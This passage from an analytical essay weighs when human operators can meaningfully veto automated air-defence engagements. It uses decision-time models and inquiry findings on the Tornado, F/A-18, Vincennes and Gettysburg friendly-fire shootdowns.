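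Inagaki's model allows for false alerts and for a pilot who misreads the situation or hesitates, and it assigns a loss to each wrong or late decision. By comparing the expected losses, he proved that neither the pilot nor the computer should always have the authority. The pilot should have it well below V1, and the computer should have it very close to V1 if the pilot might hesitate. Between those speeds, the choice depends on the situation.

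The same reasoning gives a crossover time for a missile crew. Suppose the machine is wrong 5 percent of the time, and an alert operator, who takes a median of 7 seconds to decide, is wrong in 3 percent of the decisions made before the deadline. If all errors are equally bad and a late decision counts as an error, the operator fails about 3 percent of the time with 30 seconds available and about 9 percent with 15. The operator and the machine have equal failure rates at roughly 19 seconds. With less time than that, the machine should decide, even though the operator makes fewer errors when deciding in time. If the machine were wrong 20 percent of the time, the crossover would come at about 11 seconds.

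Inagaki notes that Aegis already has a fully automated mode for when the operator may be unable to finish in time. He also considered whether a better display could make the transfer of authority unnecessary, using aircraft takeoff as an example. An "engine failure" message means the pilot should stop if the plane is below V1, the takeoff decision speed, and continue if it is above, so he proposed showing "Go" or "Abort" instead. In experiments, improving the interface helped less than letting authority pass between pilot and computer.

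Inagaki's calculation is difficult to apply to missile defense because it needs an error rate for the machine, and nobody outside the armed forces has a good one for a classifier in a crowded sky. The calculation also determines only who should decide, not what the decision should be. A machine with authority could either shoot at a doubtful track or hold fire.

Inagaki and Sheridan's *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (2012) extended the argument to cars by comparing a computer that warns the driver to brake with one that brakes by itself. Both work only if the computer detects the danger and detects that the driver isn't responding. The warning also requires the driver to react properly, and multiplying by the probability of that can't raise the chance of avoiding the crash. Automatic braking therefore prevents at least as many accidents as a warning does.

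Automatic braking also does more harm than a warning when the computer is wrong. Both systems react to a safe road equally often, but false braking can cause a rear-end collision, while a false warning only annoys the driver. The computer could reduce false alarms by watching the road longer before reacting, but that would leave the driver less time to respond to a warning. Missile crews face the same tradeoff, because a few more seconds of tracking may correct a wrong classification but leave the operator less time to check it.

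### A veto also stops correct shots

People who argue for human control usually count the wrong shots a veto would prevent, but they should also count the correct shots it would stop. No public source appears to give rates for either, so the following numbers are illustrative.

Suppose a system in automatic mode makes 1,000 engagements, of which 10 are wrong, and the operator stops half of the wrong ones, as in the 50 percent example above, but also mistakenly vetoes 1 percent of the 990 correct ones. The vetoes then prevent 5 wrong shots and let about 10 real threats through. If each error leads to ten deaths, the vetoes prevent 50 deaths and cause about 100.

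The veto is worthwhile only if

*e* × *c* × *W* > (1 − *e*) × *f* × *M*,

where *e* is the share of engagements that are wrong, *c* the share of those that the operator stops, and *f* the share of correct shots that the operator stops by mistake. *W* and *M* are the costs of a wrong shot and a missed threat. With equal costs, the operator in the example breaks even at a false-veto rate of about 0.5 percent. If a missed missile would kill 100 people instead of ten, that falls to 0.05 percent, or one in 2,000. *M* is lower if the interceptor might have missed anyway, or if the crew can still fire a second one.

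Short deadlines make the condition much harder to meet. If the operator has 7 seconds and the median time for a correct takeover is 20, the operator would stop only about 1 percent of wrong shots. If a false veto and a wrong shot are equally harmful, takeover would then break even at about one false veto in 9,000 correct shots. False vetoes would probably not fall as fast as correct ones, because an operator can hold fire on a hunch without taking the time to understand the track.

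If every shot requires approval and the alert operator has 15 seconds per engagement, about 63 of the 990 real threats get through because the approval comes too late. Approval prevents at most 10 wrong shots, so it is worth this loss only if a wrong shot is more than six times as bad as a missed threat. With 30 seconds, only about 2 threats get through for this reason. Approval can then be the better choice if the operator refuses a good share of the wrong shots and very few of the right ones.

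The share of wrong engagements can also change from one hour to the next. If the system fires at 99 missiles and one misclassified friendly aircraft during a heavy raid, 1 percent of its engagements are wrong. After the raid it might fire at one missile and one friendly aircraft, and half are wrong. An operator who still stops half the wrong shots could then stop up to half the correct ones before the veto did more harm than good, if both errors are again counted as equally bad. A crew could therefore be right to leave the system in automatic mode during the raid but badly wrong to do so an hour later, when most of the tracks are friendly aircraft coming home.

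## What happened when Patriot and Aegis crews had to judge the automation?

Official investigators have reconstructed four cases in which a Patriot or Aegis crew shot down an aircraft by mistake: a British Tornado and a U.S. Navy F/A-18 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an Iranian airliner in 1988, and another Navy F/A-18 in December 2024. They estimated that the crew had about one minute to decide in one case and more than three minutes in another. An operator should need less time than that to judge a single track, which suggests that lack of time was not the main cause of those two mistakes.

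### The Tornado and the minute before launch

In the early hours of March 23, 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. It had just begun to descend and was at about 18,000 feet when a Patriot missile hit it, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes what a board of inquiry learned from the wreckage, the flight recorder, and British and American witnesses.

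The Patriot crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Tornado appeared on their display with the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on a radar's emissions, and it seemed to be heading for them. Their equipment sent a radio identification query and got no answer. The track met all the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the rules of engagement let the battery defend itself, so the crew fired.

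Patriot's software treats the lack of a friendly reply as one sign of a hostile missile, so the missing reply did not independently confirm the label, although it may have seemed to. The other main sign was the flight profile. Its criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a jet descending toward its base could meet them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

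The Tornado didn't respond because its identification equipment had a fault, most likely a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment. Loading it might not have saved the aircraft, because a complete loss of power could have prevented a response to either code. The board still counted the missing code as a contributory factor.

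The crew had few other ways to find out who was flying there. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery. The board thought a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognize a friendly aircraft that could not identify itself.

Some accounts of the shootdown give the crew less than 10 seconds to decide, but the board put it at about one minute. In the lognormal model, an operator who typically needs 20 seconds would finish in time in 8 percent of attempts if given 10 seconds and 99 percent if given 60. The shorter figure might describe the last part of the minute, after the crew had checked for a reply, but the board didn't break the minute down.

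According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the Tornado was about 16 miles, or one minute's flying time, from the battery when the missile hit it. That would mean a speed of 960 miles per hour, far too fast for a jet returning to base. At a more plausible 250 meters per second, the aircraft would have needed more than a minute and a half to cover that distance. If the distance is right, the interceptor probably flew for close to 20 seconds, during which the crew could still have aborted.

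The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training concentrated on generic threats instead of false alarms. The Army emphasized speed because some missiles left little time to respond. For example, crews had roughly 90 seconds to detect and engage Iraq's short-range FROG-7 missiles, according to the Arms Control Association.

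Waiting also seems dangerous to a crew that believes a missile is heading for its radar. Suppose a real missile would have killed four people in the Patriot cabin, while a mistaken shot would kill the two in the Tornado. Firing then reduces expected deaths only if the chance that the track is a missile is greater than one in three. The threshold falls if losing the radar would also expose the troops the battery was protecting. Without the codes or a wider picture of the airspace, the crew had no good way to estimate the chance of a missile, so they relied on the label.

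Accounts differ on whether a person ordered the shot. An article in Breaking Defense says that Patriot batteries were in automatic mode. A report by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) says that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. The British account fits the CSET report better, because it describes a crew that had a minute to decide and then launched. Both versions could be partly true, since Hawley mentions an automatic mode specifically for ballistic missiles, and a battery might have used it while leaving other threats to the crew. In that case, the Tornado crew died because a person approved a wrong shot rather than being too slow to veto it.

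U.S. Central Command, which also investigated, attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's failed transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, who had fired in "perceived self-defense," according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board also found that the crew had followed the rules, but it counted those rules among the causes. The transponder fault made the Tornado look suspicious, and under the loose criteria and the firing doctrine, that was enough to get it shot down.

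### The F/A-18 and the order to get ready

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a "second look" before Patriot fired. Hawley reports that they had the batteries put their launchers on standby but left the software in automatic mode. Patriot could keep tracking threats but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready.

In early April, electromagnetic interference caused Patriot to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only that they prepare to fire. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired at once. The director either didn't know about the mode or forgot it under pressure.

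The interceptor was a PAC-3, which turns on its own radar seeker as it nears the target. According to Hawley, the seeker looked for the ballistic missile, found nothing, and picked up a nearby Navy F/A-18 instead. The impact killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew for certain what they had hit.

While the launchers were on standby, the director had extra time to question the track, but didn't know that the next order would cut that time short. Once the launchers were ready, nobody had a realistic chance to veto the shot. If the batteries had switched to semi-automatic mode first, the same order would have done what the director intended.

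After launch, the only option was to abort. According to public figures compiled by Jones and colleagues, a PAC-3 covers its full 20-kilometer range in about 14 seconds, so the director had at most that long. In the lognormal model, an operator who typically needs 20 seconds would finish within 14 seconds in about a quarter of attempts. The real odds were probably worse, because the director first had to realize that the order had caused a launch and then reach the battery that had fired.

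An Army board of inquiry nevertheless recommended that a general formally reprimand the director for not terminating the engagement, because it believed there had been enough evidence after launch to do so. Hawley considered the reprimand unwarranted and called the board's reasoning an obvious case of hindsight bias. He thought the crews in both shootdowns had done what their training and commanders encouraged.

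Hawley's objection seems right about the failure to abort. A board that already knows the track was false can find the evidence much faster than someone who has a few seconds and believes a missile is coming. The order itself is easier to criticize, because a tactical director should know what mode the batteries are in. But commanders share the responsibility, because they had introduced a safeguard that depended on everyone remembering that "ready" also meant "fire."

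### Why Hawley looked beyond the crews

U.S. Patriot units made 11 engagements during the invasion, according to Hawley's 2007 review. Nine destroyed ballistic missiles and two destroyed friendly aircraft, an error rate of 18 percent. With so few engagements, a standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 52 percent, so the rate shows that the problem was serious but is a poor guide to how often it would recur.

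Major General Vane asked Hawley's team in 2004 how such accidents had become almost inevitable. The team traced them to decisions made years before the war. Designers had automated functions without working out what operators would have left to do, or whether they could do it. After Patriot's apparent success in 1991, the Army came to expect crews to trust the system without question. It tested crews on routine drills, so they could look ready for combat without having practiced an ambiguous case. Its personnel system also put inexperienced people in key positions in the battery and battalion cabins.

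The Army's board of inquiry also judged Patriot "too lethal" for crews with such limited training. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with reprimanding one officer, unless the board thought a better-prepared director would have aborted in time.

Hawley is not a neutral witness, because he had warned about Patriot's automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. He reports that a member of the Army's investigating team told him the paper had predicted everything that happened, but general warnings about automation fit many accidents after the fact. Still, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reached similar conclusions in its own review. It found a chain of failures, "some human and some machine," as quoted by CSET. The board faulted Patriot's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software as poorly suited to the mission.

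The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more awareness and control of each engagement, and training them on confusing scenarios that included surprises. The F/A-18 case supports the first recommendation, because the system fired when nobody intended it to. The Tornado case supports it less clearly, because a person had probably approved that shot. Putting a person in the loop would not have helped without better codes, criteria and training. Hawley later made this point when he remarked that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

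### USS Vincennes, where the data were right

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The captain, Will Rogers, ordered the shot after his crew told him that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending toward the ship. The automation did not choose the target or fire by itself.

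The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared those reports with the data the ship's computers had recorded. The airliner had climbed steadily from takeoff until the missiles hit it, stayed in its assigned airway, and sent a civilian transponder code. Aegis had worked as designed. The flight lasted about seven minutes, and the investigators estimated that the captain decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after he first learned of a possible threat.

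The error began when an operator briefly received a military code that the crew associated with F-14s. The code probably came from an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, the airfield the airliner had just left, because the operator had kept the equipment's range setting on the airfield instead of moving it with the track. After hearing "F-14," some of the crew interpreted everything else to match. The investigators called this "scenario fulfillment" and thought it explained why a crew member reported falling altitudes when the display showed them rising.

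The Vincennes crew were also under severe stress. They were fighting Iranian boats, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. A year earlier, an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark. The crew radioed the airliner several times but got no reply.

The display showed the aircraft's altitude correctly but made it easy to misread. The altitude appeared as a changing number on a small readout, so an operator had to compare successive values to tell a climb from a descent. Officers in the Navy's later decision-making experiments made a similar mistake when they remembered a descending aircraft as climbing. An analyst quoted by the American Homefront Project (2025) concludes that what people see on a screen can be deceptive, but that applies to the brief military code, not the altitude.

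The captain of the USS Sides, a nearby frigate, was following the same aircraft and judged that it was not a threat. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the Sides was not in a gun battle and its captain did not have to decide whether to fire. But his judgment suggests that an experienced officer could reach the right conclusion in the time available.

More time might have helped if someone had used it to recheck the altitude. But the captain already had 11 times the 20 seconds that an operator typically needs in the slower version of the model. Most of the crew's later reports reinforced the initial misidentification, so extra minutes could also have made the crew more confident in it.

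### USS Gettysburg and the returning jets

The cruiser USS Gettysburg was in charge of air defense for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman's strike group in the Red Sea. Shortly before midnight GMT on December 21, 2024 (December 22 local time), it fired at two of the carrier's F/A-18s. The Navy released a heavily redacted investigation a year later. The timeline below comes mainly from Seck's *Five minutes of chaos*, and the radar details come from TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

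| Time (GMT) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 5 p.m. | Aircraft leave for strikes on Houthi targets in Yemen |
| 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m. | Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share positions, fails |
| Until shortly before 11:25 p.m. | The cruiser limits its main radar's coverage while its helicopter lands |
| 11:25 p.m. | A lawyer on the strike group's staff sees friendly symbols on a track that others had labeled a cruise missile |
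| 11:25 to 11:26 p.m. | The cruiser fires one SM-2 missile at each of two F/A-18s |
| Until almost 11:30 p.m. | The strike group's battle watch captain gives no order to stop |

The first F/A-18 was a refueling aircraft on its way to land on the carrier. Its two crew members saw the missile change course toward them and ejected just before it hit. About a minute later, the second jet's crew saw another missile coming. The pilot used the afterburners to speed away, and the missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind them.

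The cruiser's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles like those the Houthis had been firing at the group. They believed all friendly aircraft had already landed, and the system listed the two jets as "unknown" rather than "friendly." The equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had been failing intermittently for weeks, but according to TWZ the people on watch did not know it was out of order. They therefore had no reason to discount a missing reply. The radar on an early-warning aircraft overhead also had problems.

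The limited radar coverage probably made things worse. The crew had to rebuild their picture of the sky just before the decision, much like the participants in the naval monitoring experiment whose screens went blank while the aircraft kept moving. Unlike the crew, those participants had a signal that the display was about to return, and they could trust what it showed.

Seck's headline refers to the almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement in which the battle watch captain did not order a halt. This officer worked for the strike group, not the cruiser. The cruiser fired both missiles within roughly the first minute, after which a halt order would have been too late to save either jet. An immediate order might have saved the second. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, but the accounts do not make clear whether this was before the second launch. TWZ reports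 that the crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

The same accounts do not give the time the cruiser's captain had between seeing each track and deciding to fire. If he thought he was facing a subsonic missile close to the sea, he may have believed he had about the 40 seconds estimated for that case. The jets posed no danger, so waiting would have done no harm. As with the Tornado, the misidentification created a false deadline, which discouraged the checks that could have revealed the mistake.

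The investigators concluded that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. They called his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent," according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). But they also blamed people throughout the chain of command for missing warning signs, keeping quiet about concerns and relying too much on the ship's technology. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) quotes their finding that watchstanders across the strike group had "sufficient information and the time required" to prevent the incident. The investigators thought the admiral in charge should have stopped the second shot.

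Hawley's complaint about hindsight could apply here too, since the investigators knew from the start that the tracks were jets. But the finding has better support than the Army board's criticism in 2003, because at least one person, the staff lawyer, recognized the mistake as it happened. The lawyer saw friendly symbols at 11:25, but that information did not reach the captain who was firing.

The Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only 7 of the previous 45 days and had not helped plan the strikes. Its captain was surprised when jets returning from the strikes were reassigned to defend against drones and missiles, and he called his superiors with concerns. The summary in *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025) emphasizes poor cohesion and a lack of joint training and "forceful backup," the Navy's term for subordinates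 speaking up when they see a mistake. It does not mention the faulty equipment.

That omission matters because Navy officers told TWZ they had found the identification fault across the fleet. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million on correcting Aegis problems. The captain lost his command in January 2025. He made the wrong decision, but the system had left friendly aircraft unidentified, and his team didn't know this could happen.

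The Gettysburg had far better equipment than the Vincennes. TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*, published before the Navy released its findings, presents the shootdown as especially puzzling because the ship had modern sensors and networking. The investigation partly explains the shootdown by showing that the crew expected the network to identify friendly aircraft and didn't notice when it failed, so they treated the missing identification as a sign that the aircraft might not be friendly.

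### Two services, similar machines

Before the Navy published its findings on the Gettysburg, CSET had used Patriot and Aegis to show that organizations can produce different kinds of error with similar technology. Both systems offer much the same choice of modes, but the two services taught people to use them differently.

According to CSET, the Army tended to rely on automation, while the Navy tended to rely on human judgment. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, on the grounds that ballistic missiles leave very little time to decide. On an Aegis ship, several trained sailors help identify a track, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that identification equipment might malfunction and told crews to send aircraft to look at an unidentified contact.

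The comparison fits the earlier shootdowns fairly well. In 2003, Patriot crews trusted their system when it was wrong. The Vincennes crew had accurate data in 1988 but overrode it. CSET concluded that neither approach is fail-safe.

The Gettysburg case complicates the contrast between Patriot and Aegis crews, because a Navy crew trained in what CSET calls a bias toward the human still relied too heavily on what the technology showed. A person decided to fire, but based that decision on an identification system that had failed. Automation bias can therefore affect a crew even when the weapon never fires by itself, if the crew depends on the machine to identify targets.

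The Navy's manual may help explain this. It advised crews to direct aircraft to the contact, but said that if time was short and no correct reply came, they "must assume that the contact is an enemy." A crew that followed this rule would treat a broken transponder, or broken equipment on its own ship, as evidence of an attack. Published accounts do not show whether the Gettysburg still followed a similar rule 33 years later, but its crew interpreted the missing identification the same way.

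None of this proves that the Army's approach was as safe as the Navy's. According to Seck, Houthi forces had tried to attack Navy ships more than 200 times since October 2023, and the Gettysburg fired its two wrong shots within about a minute of each other. Patriot's two wrong shots came in only 11 engagements. Attempted attacks aren't the same as engagements, so we can't compare the rates directly, but the Navy's error rate was probably lower. Patriot in 2003 also had to defend troops under airspace crowded with returning aircraft, which made mistakes more likely however the Army trained its crews.

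### When time was the problem

The lognormal model gives a rough idea of whether each crew could have reached a judgment before the deadline. The figures below assume an operator who typically needs 20 seconds to do so.

| Case | Available time | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado, before launch | about 60 s | 99% |
| F/A-18 in 2003, veto after the launchers were ready | practically none | practically zero |
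| F/A-18 in 2003, abort in flight | 14 s at most | 24% at most |
| Vincennes, captain's decision | about 220 s | over 99.9% |
| Gettysburg, second jet | about 60 s at most | 99% at most |

The 2003 F/A-18 shootdown is the only clear case of too little time, and even there the shortage began with a misunderstood order. The director could have asked which mode the batteries were in before the order, but once it was given, the system acted faster than anyone could correct it. More time before launch would have helped only if the director had known there was something to check.

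The Vincennes case shows most clearly that time alone is not enough. The captain had minutes to decide and the data were correct, but the people reporting to him had misread the data. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had enough time to doubt the label, but lacked the codes and connections that might have resolved the doubt, and their training discouraged waiting. The Gettysburg's captain lacked a reliable display, and his team did not tell him what others in the strike group could see.

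The model's high percentages give only the chance that a crew finishes its judgment in time, not the chance that the judgment is correct. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado finished in time but judged wrongly. In every case except the 2003 F/A-18, the crew either failed to notice the problem or misjudged it.

People also shoot down friendly aircraft without an automated missile defense. Reports suggest that a human pilot was responsible for the loss of three U.S. F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports that an F-16 went down on December 4 because another American aircraft had incorrectly targeted it, according to Central Command's preliminary findings. Returning every decision to a person would therefore not eliminate mistaken shootdowns.

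### Vetoes that worked

Mistaken shootdowns are a biased sample of what crews do. They leave wreckage and usually lead to an inquiry, but the public rarely hears about it when an operator notices a mistake and holds fire.

The closest thing to a publicly known veto may have happened on the cruiser Gettysburg, which targeted a third friendly aircraft that night but did not fire at it. The published accounts give no reason. Somebody may have recognized the jet, a cease-fire call may finally have got through, or the crew may not have finished the engagement. The public knows about this aircraft only because the ship had already shot down another.

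Other narrow escapes had little to do with a crew's judgment. Boese reports in *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* that Patriot targeted a third coalition aircraft in 2003, and that the pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and attacked it. According to Business Insider, a German warship fired at an American Reaper drone over the Red Sea in February 2024, but the missiles failed to reach it because the ship's radar malfunctioned. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls with Patriot's automatic mode in the 1991 Gulf War, but doesn't explain how they ended safely.

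Boese also reports that Patriot units did not fire at six Iraqi ballistic missiles in 2003 because of where the missiles were predicted to land. This shows that the units could hold fire on a real missile, but not that people can catch the system's mistakes, because the missiles were correctly identified and the decision relied on their predicted impact points.

The public record has no count of successful vetoes, so it cannot show how often takeover works. The two wrong Patriot shootdowns in 2003 are consistent with crews having caught half of all wrong engagements (two of four) or 90 percent (18 of 20).

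The sample also leaves out engagements with the shortest deadlines. Against a supersonic missile, the crew usually sets the mode in advance, so investigators have no individual decision to examine afterward. The well-documented cases are mostly ones in which people had time to make a wrong decision, so they are not evidence that lack of time is unimportant for faster threats.

Operational tests could provide some of the missing numbers, because testers can count both the errors that crews catch and those they miss. Hawley wrote in 2017 that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events departed from the script and operators faced situations they had not trained for. He did not say how many of these errors the crews caught.

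## Does the operator's role become nominal when time runs short?

The operator's role is nominal when the person is formally in charge but lacks the time or information to change a wrong decision. A crew that never vetoes a shot may be in this position, or its weapon may have made no mistakes. In either case, an outside observer would see a trained person at a console who could in principle intervene.

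An operator's role in a particular engagement is more than nominal if the operator has all of the following:

- time to judge the track before the deadline
- information that the machine lacks
- authority to disagree with the machine
- a way to disagree that would change the outcome

An officer needs both time and information beyond the machine's label to make a real decision. Even with a full minute, an officer who has only the label can only repeat it, and one who recognizes a friendly jet just as the interceptor hits it is too late to act.

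Other writers have proposed similar lists. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) want operators to understand the situation and how the system picks targets, including its known weaknesses, and to be able to question the machine's choice and abort. Article 36, the British organization that introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, asked for adequate information, a positive action by a person to start the attack, and accountability afterward. Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, objects that accountability comes after the attack and does not affect how the weapon behaves. The positive action is also a weak requirement, because pressing a button satisfies it even if the person could not have known the attack was a mistake.

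A person can have a real role under the four-part test and still make the wrong decision, as the captain of the Vincennes did when he shot down an airliner. He had more than three minutes, full authority, a radio, and a nearby ship following the same aircraft, and holding fire would have saved the airliner.

### Four operators

| Operator | Time to judge | Information the machine lacks | Authority to disagree | Effect of disagreeing |
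|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron Dome officer approving a shot at Eilat | 15 s at most | Whether the track is a bird or cloud, or belongs to fighting across the border | Yes | No launch |
| Patriot operator with a veto in automatic mode | About 30 s against a ballistic missile, less if the system fires early | Return routes and other units' reports, if the communications work | Yes, but training may discourage it | No launch, or an abort in flight |
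| Aegis captain facing a possible aircraft | Often minutes | Radio replies, flight schedules, other ships' views | Yes | No launch |
| C-RAM gun operator facing a mortar bomb | About 11 s | Whether a friendly helicopter is in the way | Yes | The gun holds fire |

At Eilat, an alert Iron Dome officer would usually finish judging a track in time. At a border town, with about 7 seconds, the officer would finish only about half the time. Since nothing launches without approval, an officer who can't judge each track in time has to settle on a policy, which will be to approve when rockets are falling on a town. Bode and Watts describe this shift in general terms, saying that a requirement for approval can in practice become a time-limited veto when a system runs at machine speed.

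The Patriot veto is the weakest of the four roles. Nothing prompts the operator to look for an error, and the experiments on monitoring give no upper limit on how long an operator might take to notice one. The role is therefore nominal for most tracks, but it can be real for a track the operator was already watching with suspicion.

An Aegis captain can have a real role against an aircraft but only a nominal one against a supersonic missile that leaves two seconds to respond. The C-RAM operator has little more time than the Iron Dome officer at the border, but faces a much narrower question. An operator who keeps track of the helicopters before anyone fires a mortar already has most of the answer when the mortar bomb appears, so 11 seconds may be enough.

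### Crews that always agree

Time is only one of the four conditions, and Hawley thinks the operator's role can become nominal even when there is plenty of time. When a crew lacks proper training, he argues, its automated weapon is "de facto" fully automated. The Pentagon requires "positive human control" over such weapons, but in his experience developers and commanders thought little more than "a warm body" at the console met the requirement.

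The crew Hawley describes lacks the knowledge to recognize when the system is wrong, even though it may have the time, the authority and a working switch. It therefore agrees every time, and the weapon does what it would have done without a crew. Hawley is not confident that training can fix this. He no longer knows what "adequately trained" means for people who supervise a nearly autonomous weapon, because the job demands long vigilance and broad situation awareness, and people are very poor at sustaining either.

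Hawley's claim fits crews that defer to the machine, as the Army taught Patriot crews to do before 2003, but it doesn't fit every poorly trained crew. Some would freeze, which in semi-automatic mode would keep the weapon from firing, and others would veto good shots or misread a correct display. Such crews still affect the outcome, but they make it worse. Hawley gives no figures for how often crews went along with wrong engagements, so his claim is an expert's judgment, supported by two shootdowns and by what he saw in tests.

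He also does not want a person involved in every shot. He warns that operators who trust the automation too little and supervise it too closely could be overwhelmed in a saturation attack by ballistic missiles.

Davidovic (2022) goes further in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, arguing that whether a weapon works better with a person in the loop is a question of fact. For a ship defending itself at superhuman speed, the answer may be no. If so, most people who insist on a human would lose their main reason, which is safety. This is a strong argument for the shortest deadlines. In the earlier illustration with 15 seconds per engagement, requiring approval let through about 63 of 990 real threats. But the answer depends on what the tests include. If every track in a trial is a missile, the person can only add delay, so the trial will favor full automation without testing whether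 that person would have prevented an attack on a friendly jet.

Davidovic's other argument applies even when there is enough time. Developers test a weapon together with its operators, and if they perform badly together, the developers change the display or the training until operators give the right answer more often. Davidovic imagines a targeting aid whose testers keep distrusting a correct identification because something beside the target looks like a school bus. The developers remove the misleading object from the display, and the testers agree with the machine. The test results may justify each such change, but the finished display makes it easy to agree, and if a real school bus is ever in that spot, the operator may not see it.

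Trabucco gives a simpler example of the same problem. An operator who reads that a target is 95 percent likely to be an enemy may respond differently from one who reads that there is a 5 percent chance it is not. The numbers are equivalent, so any difference between the two decisions comes from the designer's choice of wording.

### A study of 28 air defenses

Bode and Watts offer the broadest evidence that the human role has shrunk. They catalogued 28 air defense systems that at least 60 countries have operated: 11 close-in weapons such as Phalanx, 11 area defenses such as Patriot and Iron Dome, and 6 ballistic missile defenses. They drew on manufacturers' publicity, defense ministries, think tanks, databases and press reports. For each system, they recorded which steps the software performs and how upgrades changed this. Where they could, they also recorded the time from detection to engagement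 in automatic mode and the number of targets the system can track or engage at once, as rough indicators of how much room a person has to intervene.

Five of the close-in weapons reportedly need about 6 seconds from detection to engagement. Russia's S-400, a long-range system, needs 9 or 10 seconds and can reportedly engage up to 36 targets at once. People who helped design India's ballistic missile defense described it as so automated that a person might be needed only to abort an interception. Bode and Watts conclude that decades of small upgrades have left operators with minimal but "impossibly complex" roles, and that in some situations human control has become meaningless. They add that armed forces now treat this as normal without having openly debated it.

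In the lognormal model, an alert operator who typically needs 7 seconds would finish within 6 seconds in 38 percent of attempts, and one who typically needs 20 seconds would do so in fewer than 1 percent. So the conclusion looks right for a veto over a close-in weapon in automatic mode. It doesn't carry over to approvals, because the weapon's response time is how soon it can fire, and a weapon that needs approval can often wait longer. A gun that could fire 6 seconds after detection might still hit the missile if the operator took 10.

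The catalogue also describes what the systems can do, not necessarily how crews use them. Bode and Watts acknowledge that they could not observe the systems in operation, that manufacturers may exaggerate, and that the rules of engagement are hard to know from outside and change with the conflict. In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, submitted to the British Parliament in April 2023, Watts wrote that open sources give a general understanding of how such systems could use automation, but that the operator's part in authorizing a strike "cannot be verified."

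Bode and Watts examined actual shootdowns involving Aegis, Patriot, and the Russian-made Buk and Tor. All of these cases were failures, and they chose the airliner cases for their prominence, so the evidence can show how supervision breaks down but not how often. Their report also gets an important detail of the Vincennes case backward. It states that the ship's instruments correctly showed the airliner descending, but the Navy's investigators found that it had climbed throughout. The error doesn't undermine the larger argument, since the crew disregarded correct data either way.

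### Rockets and aircraft

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, wrote in 2020 that Iron Dome and Phalanx seemed to stay within the bounds of meaningful human control. It gave three reasons: the systems operate within tight parameters in fairly controlled environments, they target munitions rather than people, and a person has an opportunity to override them. Bode and Watts quote these reasons in order to dispute them.

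The opportunity to override is the weakest of these, given a response time of 6 seconds. The point about munitions is stronger. A rocket has nobody aboard, and its path shows roughly where it will land, so a computer can calculate the landing point far better than a person can. Wrongly shooting at it wastes an interceptor and may drop debris. Human judgment may therefore have little to add.

For a suspected rocket heading for a town, with no friendly aircraft nearby, the earlier firing threshold, *W* / (*W* + *M*), is close to zero because the deaths from a wrong shot (*W*) are close to zero. Almost nothing an officer could learn in 10 seconds would make holding fire the better choice. If a ship's crew instead sees a track that is either a missile that would kill 20 sailors or an airliner with 200 people aboard, the threshold is 200/220, or about 91 percent. A captain who is 95 percent sure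 the track is a missile may well drop below that threshold after learning that it is following a civilian airway. In this case a person's information can change the right decision, and most of that information (a flight schedule, a radio reply, another ship's opinion) is not in the radar data.

Lieutenant Kisilov's decision at Eilat falls between these cases, because he had to judge whether the rockets were real and aimed at Israel, and a wasted interceptor matters more when stocks are low.

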